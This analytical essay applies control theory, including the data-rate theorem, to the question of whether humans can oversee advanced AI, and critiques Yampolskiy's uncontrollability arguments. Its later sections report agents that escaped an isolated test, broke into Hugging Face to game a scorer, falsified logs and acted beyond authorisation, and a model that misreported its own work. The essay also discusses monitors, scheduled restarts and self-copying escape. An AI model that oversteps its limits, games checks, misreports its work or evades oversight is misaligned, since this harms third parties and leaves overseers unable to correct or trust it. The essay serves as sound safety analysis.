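Control engineering has a related result, the internal model principle. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises it, a controller that regulates perfectly against a class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. But preventing harm doesn't require perfect regulation. Suppose the plant is x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + u(k) + 0.3, where 0.3 is a constant disturbance. To bring the state to exactly zero, the operator needs a correction that matches the disturbance. She needs no model to keep the state below 1, because if it starts at zero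 and she does nothing, it only rises towards 0.6.

People who build a restraint need to know something about what it has to withstand. A prison architect can ignore the prisoners' thoughts but has to know whether they can cut through steel. Even an upper limit on a superintelligence's abilities may be hard to establish. This is a serious objection to relying on confinement, and it is based on evidence about what AI can do to its restraints.

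### How much regulation an observation can buy

Conant and Ashby also distinguish regulators that react to errors from those that react to the causes of errors. Part of a cow's brain responds by generating heat after its blood cools, but sensors in its skin can detect cold air before that. An overseer who waits for harm before pressing the stop button can't prevent the first harm, so she has to observe its causes.

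Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, limit what such observations can achieve. Their bound, which also appears in their earlier paper *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, is

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X; A).

ΔH is the amount by which a policy lowers the entropy of a system in one step. ΔH_blind is the largest reduction any policy could achieve without observing the system, from any starting distribution. I(X; A), the mutual information between the state X and the action A, is the number of bits the action reveals about the state. Observing the system can therefore add at most one bit of entropy reduction for each bit of information about the state that the controller uses.

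*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) explains the bound with a guessing game. A computer secretly picks one of the 32 five-digit binary strings, each with equal probability. The player then enters a string. If it matches, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise, it outputs the string it picked. The player tries to minimize the entropy of the output. The results below are for a player who sees some of the digits before she guesses, copies those, and fills in the rest with ones.

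| Digits seen | Entropy of the output, in bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 |
| 1 | 4.85 |
| 2 | 4.64 |
| 3 | 4.11 |
| 4 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 0 |

The first digit lowers the entropy by less than a tenth of a bit, while the fifth lowers it by 2.83 bits. The limit of one bit per bit therefore applies to the total, and a single observation can lower the entropy by more. In this game, ΔH_blind is 1 bit. The bound allows a player who sees all five digits to reduce the entropy by at most 6 bits, and she reduces it by 5, from 5 to zero.

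Information doesn't help a player who uses it badly. If she sees the whole string and enters its exact opposite, her action contains all 5 bits of information about the string but never matches it, so the entropy stays at 5 bits. Similarly, a person may receive complete records of an AI's work and still be unable to pick out the action she should stop.

The bound allows for good regulation without any observation. Earplugs reduce the noise a person hears without detecting any sound, whereas noise-cancelling headphones have to detect the sound to cancel it. A working stop button is like the earplugs. If a machine is equally likely to be in any of 16 states and the button switches it off from all of them, pressing the button removes 4 bits of entropy without using any information about the state.

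With the cooler, no fixed setting reduces the entropy. If the 16 amounts of warming are equally likely, the operator has to learn which group of four contains today's amount. Learning this takes 2 bits and lets the operator lower the entropy from 4 bits to 2, the most the bound allows.

To apply the bound to AI, researchers would need to know how much people can achieve without observing the AI and how much of what they observe affects their decisions. They would also have to show how entropy relates to harm, since entropy measures only how varied the outcomes are.

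Ashby had already linked regulation to communication. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general's ten signallers can each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at 2 bits per letter. Together they can send him 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 per cent of the 10 million he would need for complete regulation. But a general who only has to hold one bridge can ignore most of those manoeuvres.

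### The data-rate theorem

Many systems run for more than one step, and small errors in them grow. The data-rate theorem gives the minimum rate of information people need to control such a system. Girish Nair and Robin Evans, as well as Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, proved general versions of it in the early 2000s.

Take the plant x(k+1) = 8x(k) + u(k). A sensor measures the state exactly but can send the operator only R bits per step. Suppose she knows at first that the state lies somewhere in an interval of width L. A message of R bits can divide this interval into at most 2^R parts and tell her which part contains the state. The plant then stretches that part by a factor of 8. Her input moves the whole part up or down but doesn't make it any narrower, so if the parts are equal, the new width is

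8L / 2^R.

With 2 bits per step, her uncertainty doubles each time. An interval that starts 0.01 wide is 2.56 wide after eight steps. She can't guarantee that the state is then between −1 and 1, because that range is only 2 wide. Dividing the interval unequally doesn't help, since at least one sequence of messages would still leave her with an interval at least 2.56 wide. However hard she can push, there is some starting state from which she will fail to keep the state within that range.

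With 3 bits, her uncertainty stays the same, because 2³ is 8. Without disturbances, she can keep the state within bounds but can't bring it to rest. Even small disturbances add up, so she needs more than 3 bits per step to hold the plant steady. With 4 bits, her uncertainty halves at each step before disturbances add to it. If each disturbance is at most d in size, its width settles at 4d, so she can keep the state between −1 and 1 as long as d is no more than 0.5.

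In general, a component that grows by a factor of g at each step requires log2 g bits per step, and components that decay require none. The requirements of separate growing components add up, so a plant with growth factors of 8, 2 and 0.5 needs more than 3 + 1 = 4 bits per step. This is a minimum, since delays, noisy sensors and weak motors make the task harder.

Wang and colleagues give a broader rule for AI agents, under which any disturbance entropy beyond the capacity of the regulator's channel must appear in the output. They reasonably conclude that designers should check the communication link before they refine the policy. But a system can absorb disturbances by itself, without any messages. The uncontrollable component that halves at each step, for example, stays between −1 and 1 despite endless disturbances of up to 0.4.

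The theorem also assumes that the operator can only add something to the state. If she has a switch that changes the plant from x(k+1) = 8x(k) + u(k) to x(k+1) = 0, she needs to send only one signal, provided she sends it in time.

### The argument from an overseer's bandwidth

The data-rate theorem supports a much better argument than Kalman controllability does. Suppose an AI's behaviour drifts away from what is acceptable unless it is corrected, and small departures grow. If people receive and use information about these departures more slowly than the theorem requires, and can't stop or reset the AI without that information, they can't be sure of keeping its behaviour within bounds forever. Even unlimited power to correct the AI would not make up for oversight that is too slow for the rate at which the departures grow.

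This argument uses "control" to mean prevention throughout, and it doesn't depend on the AI being hostile. If the AI does deceive its overseers, they are worse off than in the theorem, which assumes that designers can choose the most informative messages the channel can carry. An AI that decides what its overseers see may send them a great deal of text that contains no information about its departures.

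The main unknown is the AI's *divergence rate*, which nobody has measured for an AI system. Each independent way in which the AI's behaviour can depart from what is acceptable and go on to cause harm has a growth factor g over a given time, and the divergence rate is the sum of log2 g over all of them. For nonlinear systems, mathematicians have defined a similar quantity called invariance entropy, the lowest rate of information that can keep a system inside a chosen region. Using it would still require a description of the AI's dynamics.

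Suppose, for illustration, that an overseer can take in and act on 10 bits a second. If ten kinds of departure each double every hour, she needs just over 10 bits an hour, which takes her about a second. If a thousand kinds each double every minute, she needs about 17 bits a second and will fail. Without a measured rate, we can't use the theorem to determine which case is closer to the truth.

The speed or volume of an AI's work is a poor substitute for this measurement. A printing press can print a million identical pages a day with hardly any supervision, but a system that acts once a day may need close supervision if each mistake makes the next one ten times worse.

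The overseer's side is easier to measure. Suppose one in ten changes to a program contains an error, and a reviewer never raises a false alarm but catches only a quarter of the errors, roughly as in the trials that Li and Lu cite. Each verdict provides only about 0.09 bits of information about whether a change is faulty, compared with 0.47 bits from a perfect reviewer. However many pages she reads, she needs more than eleven verdicts to supply one bit.

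Researchers could estimate the divergence rate by starting several copies of an agent in slightly different situations, leaving them uncorrected, and recording how fast their behaviour separates. Most differences, such as in word choice, would be harmless, so the researchers would first have to decide which ones lead to harm. They might also miss divergence that begins only in rare circumstances, just as random prompts can miss a rare unsafe reply.

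#### How people could escape the limit

The argument doesn't apply if departures shrink by themselves. An AI that notices and corrects its own mistakes may have a divergence rate of zero, and the theorem then requires no information from the AI's overseers. The overseers would still need some evidence that the AI corrects itself.

Scheduled restarts are another option. Suppose a departure starts at 0.001, doubles every hour and becomes dangerous at 1, which it reaches after about ten hours. If people restart the AI from a saved copy every eight hours, the departure never exceeds 0.256. They can do this indefinitely without observing the AI. But a restart resets only the AI. It doesn't recover money the AI has spent or delete copies it has made of itself elsewhere, and departures of that kind can continue to grow.

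People can also delegate fast corrections to another machine. Some fighter aircraft are unstable by design, and a flight computer makes many corrections a second while the pilot chooses where to go. Only the computer needs information at a high rate. Similarly, an automatic monitor could read everything an AI agent does and block dangerous actions within milliseconds. Human supervisors would then have to keep the monitor reliable, and how much information they need for that would depend on how fast the monitor's errors grow.

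## What is left of the case against building advanced AI?

Yampolskiy concludes that people can't control advanced AI and that they shouldn't build it. In *I’m an AI expert*, a 2023 opinion piece in The Hill, he writes that the "burden of proof is on those who claim that the problem is solvable", and he takes the lack of a proof as a sign of how dangerous it would be to develop AGI. His publisher's announcement, *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, states that nobody should develop AI without proof that people can control it.

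Lifeboat Foundation's *Roman Yampolskiy* is a repost of publicity for an interview that was online by June 2026. According to the publicity, Yampolskiy is calling for a pause now because control is mathematically impossible. The wording is the promoter's, and Yampolskiy may have put it more carefully.

These statements mix three claims: that control of advanced AI is provably impossible, that nobody has proved it possible, and that building advanced AI without such a proof is too risky. Yampolskiy makes all three in the book announcement. He says of a safe design for superintelligence that "no such design is possible, it doesn't exist". He also says he has found no proof that people can control AI safely, and he adds that partial controls wouldn't be enough.

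The claims need different support and are hard to reconcile. In the opinion piece, Yampolskiy says nobody knows whether the control problem is solvable, unsolvable, undecidable or partially solvable, but anyone who had a proof of impossibility would know.

### Has anyone proved that control is impossible?

Anyone who wants to show that people can't control advanced AI has to do it without relying on Kalman controllability. A system can fail Kalman's test and still stay within safe limits forever, and almost all linear systems pass the test anyway.

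Yampolskiy suggests one in the opinion piece, where he calls uncontrollability very likely and says that one can demonstrate it "by reduction to the problem of human control". He doesn't spell out the reduction, but presumably he means that people can't fully control one another, and that an AI at least as capable as a person would be no easier to control. That is plausible if "control" means complete control, but much less so if it means preventing particular actions, because societies do that all the time. For example, a bank can require two signatures on a large transfer even though it can't control what its clerks want.

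He could reply that requiring two signatures works only because the clerks and the auditors are about equally clever. He writes that there seems to be no published evidence that a less intelligent agent can control a more intelligent one indefinitely. That may well be true, but a lack of published evidence doesn't prove that such control is impossible.

The halting problem also appears in the interview publicity. Turing showed that no single program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. As with Rice's theorem, developers don't have to judge every program, only the one they are building. The publicity also includes a warning about a machine that people "can never switch off", but someone who can't predict whether a program will finish may still be able to cut its power.

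### Nobody has proved that control is possible

Separating the two senses of "control" doesn't prove that advanced AI can be controlled, so the claim that no such proof exists still stands. Nayebi's theorems about an AI with an off switch don't prove it either, since they assume the AI already has the right priorities.

It is less clear what follows. Yampolskiy says that computer scientists normally find out whether a problem belongs to an unsolvable class before they invest in solving it. But they don't always wait for proof. Nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't factor large numbers quickly, yet banks and governments have relied for decades on encryption that fast factoring would break.

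Theorems about control apply to a model of a system. A proof that a plant stays within its limits, for example, assumes a bound on the disturbances, and mathematics cannot guarantee that real disturbances will not exceed it. Yampolskiy similarly writes that people can have only probabilistic confidence even in mathematical proofs and software, and that their ability to verify intelligent agents is "at best limited". If that is right, no proof could give certainty about a real AI, so requiring certainty before anyone builds one is a permanent ban. Such a ban might be the right policy, but its defenders should argue for it as a ban and not as a condition that developers could one day meet.

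One can accept Yampolskiy's burden of proof without accepting such a high standard. Drug companies have to show that a new medicine is safe enough to sell, but regulators ask them for clinical trials rather than a mathematical proof. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive, while how much evidence is enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

### Is the risk too high without a proof?

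Suppose that building an advanced AI brings a gain B if it goes well and a loss L if it ends in catastrophe, and that the probability of catastrophe is p. Building pays on average only if (1 − p)B is greater than pL, which means

p < B / (B + L).

If the loss would be 999 times the gain, the risk has to be below one in 1,000, and if it would be 999,999 times the gain, below one in a million. Applying this rule takes only estimates of the stakes and the risk, not matrices or reachable sets, so the argument that the risk is too high is just as strong without Kalman's theorem.

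The usual reply is that nobody demands zero risk of other technologies. People keep using aircraft and dams despite crashes and failures because the benefits are large and the accidents are rare. Yampolskiy answers that extinction is different, and that partial safety doesn't exist when extinction is possible. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary who calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, gives the same answer in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. He writes that humanity has been fortunate so far with nuclear weapons, but won't get a second chance to avoid engineering its own extinction.

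They are right that the risk of human extinction differs in an important way from the risk of a plane crash. Flying became safe partly because investigators studied the wreckage of earlier crashes. To show by trials alone that a failure is rare, engineers need a long series of trials without a failure. Nobody can run such a series for human extinction, because the first failure would end it. Developers would have to show in some other way that the risk is very low, and this is the best reason to ask them for something close to a proof.

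Engineers can estimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened from the failure rates of the parts that would all have to fail. If three safeguards each fail independently once in 100 attempts, all three fail together once in a million. But if the same weakness lets an AI past all three, they fail together once in 100 attempts. Independence is hard to assume when an intelligent system is looking for such weaknesses.

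Still, the difference doesn't bring the acceptable risk down to zero. Although extinction either happens or doesn't, cutting its probability from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would be an enormous gain. Yampolskiy concedes this in the book announcement, saying that AI may never be 100 per cent safe but that people can make it safer "in proportion to our efforts". Treating the loss as infinite would bring the acceptable risk to zero, but then leaving the AI unbuilt would also be unacceptable if there were any chance that it would have prevented extinction from another cause.

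Yampolskiy says that without an effective safety programme, a misaligned AI is "the only outcome we will get". He also mentions the argument from a tiny probability of an enormous loss, but he doesn't rely on it. If he is right about the outcome, the case against building advanced AI hardly depends on who bears the burden of proof. But his claim is a forecast, and he has to support it.

His milder proposals also need a definition of control. He suggests sorting all AI into controllable and uncontrollable systems, considering partial bans and limited moratoriums, and requiring AI to have "undo" options, limits and workings that people can understand. A regulator who sorted systems by whether users can get every output from them would ban the small language model that couldn't produce every level of formality, and would approve a chatbot that wrote anything on request. Sorting systems by whether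 unwanted outcomes can be prevented would require a list of those outcomes and evidence that the safeguards against them work.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents in an environment it had designed to isolate them from the internet, and it left some of its usual safeguards off to see what they could do. Without direction from any human, some of the agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

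METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the inquiry with a researcher from Redwood Research and found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They were also mistaken about the scorer, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the effort did nothing to improve their scores.

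Prevention failed by any reasonable list of unwanted states, and it failed over several weeks. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw an agent sending messages and reaching the internet in late May. A security alert followed on 27 June, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July the company took a compromised service offline, closed the weaknesses it knew of and resumed testing, and within about a day agents were on the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs.

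The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intrusion had affected its data. OpenAI discovered that the intruders were its own agents only after an internal alert on 19 July.

OpenAI then halted the tests and removed administrator accounts that the models had created. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down everything running on that family of models and locked away the weights. Staff found and shut down one more version on 29 July. So people could still bring the agents to rest, which is close to controllability to the origin, but they did it six days after the attack had ended. In May and June they had a switch and some of the relevant information, but they didn't understand what they were seeing. The argument from an overseer's bandwidth fits this better than any argument from Kalman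 controllability.

Nobody asked whether every possible state of the agents could be reached by some input, and the answer would have made no difference to Hugging Face. If anything, the agents were too easy to steer. OpenAI describes one that paused because it thought an action was unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent sent it permission. Other agents refused to take part. OpenAI now trains its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, so that some inputs can no longer bring them into certain states.

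OpenAI also maintains that its ordinary safeguards would have made a large difference. In a test it built afterwards, the instructions and software that surround its public products reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure, in the largest case by a factor of more than 100. It also says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight, and nobody independent has checked either claim. The Redwood researcher's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), lists the effectiveness of safeguards among the matters that the inquiry did not cover.

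### GPT-6.1 Astra

The second case involves a model that OpenAI never released. On 3 September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced that model's predecessor with an encouraging result. In a new test based on the July incident, the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But one test doesn't settle how a model behaves elsewhere. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in its simulations.

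GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped the release and gave no new date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, relaying Reuters. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In tests it sometimes carried on without asking for permission, and it didn't always report accurately what it had done.

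In this case it was uncertain whether prevention would work, so the company withheld the model. The false reports matter as much as the unauthorised actions because a supervisor who relies on a model's account of its own work can't correct what the account leaves out.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks instead of giving up partway, but worse at staying within the limits that users set. Jain called the balance between the two difficult. A user could presumably get more of the results she asked for from this model than from the one before, but could be less sure that it would do nothing else. The test results show that the power to steer grew within one product line while the power to prevent shrank, although they don't measure Kalman controllability.

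A separate incident had already led OpenAI to pause training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. On 20 September an agent in training, running on a different model, got past a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI responded far faster than in July, but if this was one of its most severe alerts, the response took longer than the half hour it had set for them in August.

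The pause was temporary. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. It had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI found a problem, held the product back and released a later version, as a car manufacturer might, whereas Yampolskiy's rule would have required a proof of control first.

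### From these agents to more capable ones

Both cases fit Yampolskiy's view that people can't control advanced AI, but they are equally consistent with the view that control is difficult and OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate. They are better evidence about the size of the risk. A leading developer missed warnings for weeks, which is a reason to expect safeguards to fail more often in practice than their designers predict.

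The successful shutdown is weak evidence that people could shut down a system that tried to avoid it. METR found that the agents had researched ways of falsifying the records of their actions, and that about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated contained small falsifications. These were mostly trials of a method for fooling the scorer, and the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. A more capable system that did try to deceive people might hide its activity until it had copied itself somewhere its owners couldn't reach. The events of July don't show whether people could stop such a system.

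Concluding from the escape that no containment can hold would be just as hasty. OpenAI had switched safeguards off, and the agents exploited particular flaws, which engineers can repair. Whether engineers can find the remaining flaws before a more capable system does depends on the abilities of both, and can't be determined from one incident. We also can't calculate a failure rate from the known incidents, because others may have gone unnoticed. OpenAI has said that its review of past tests may uncover more.

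The pauses also depended on the company's willingness to pause. OpenAI could withhold GPT-6.1 Astra because it owned the model and had looked for the problem before release. A less willing developer with the same means of stopping its model would have had just as much control over it in the engineer's sense, but would have released it in October.
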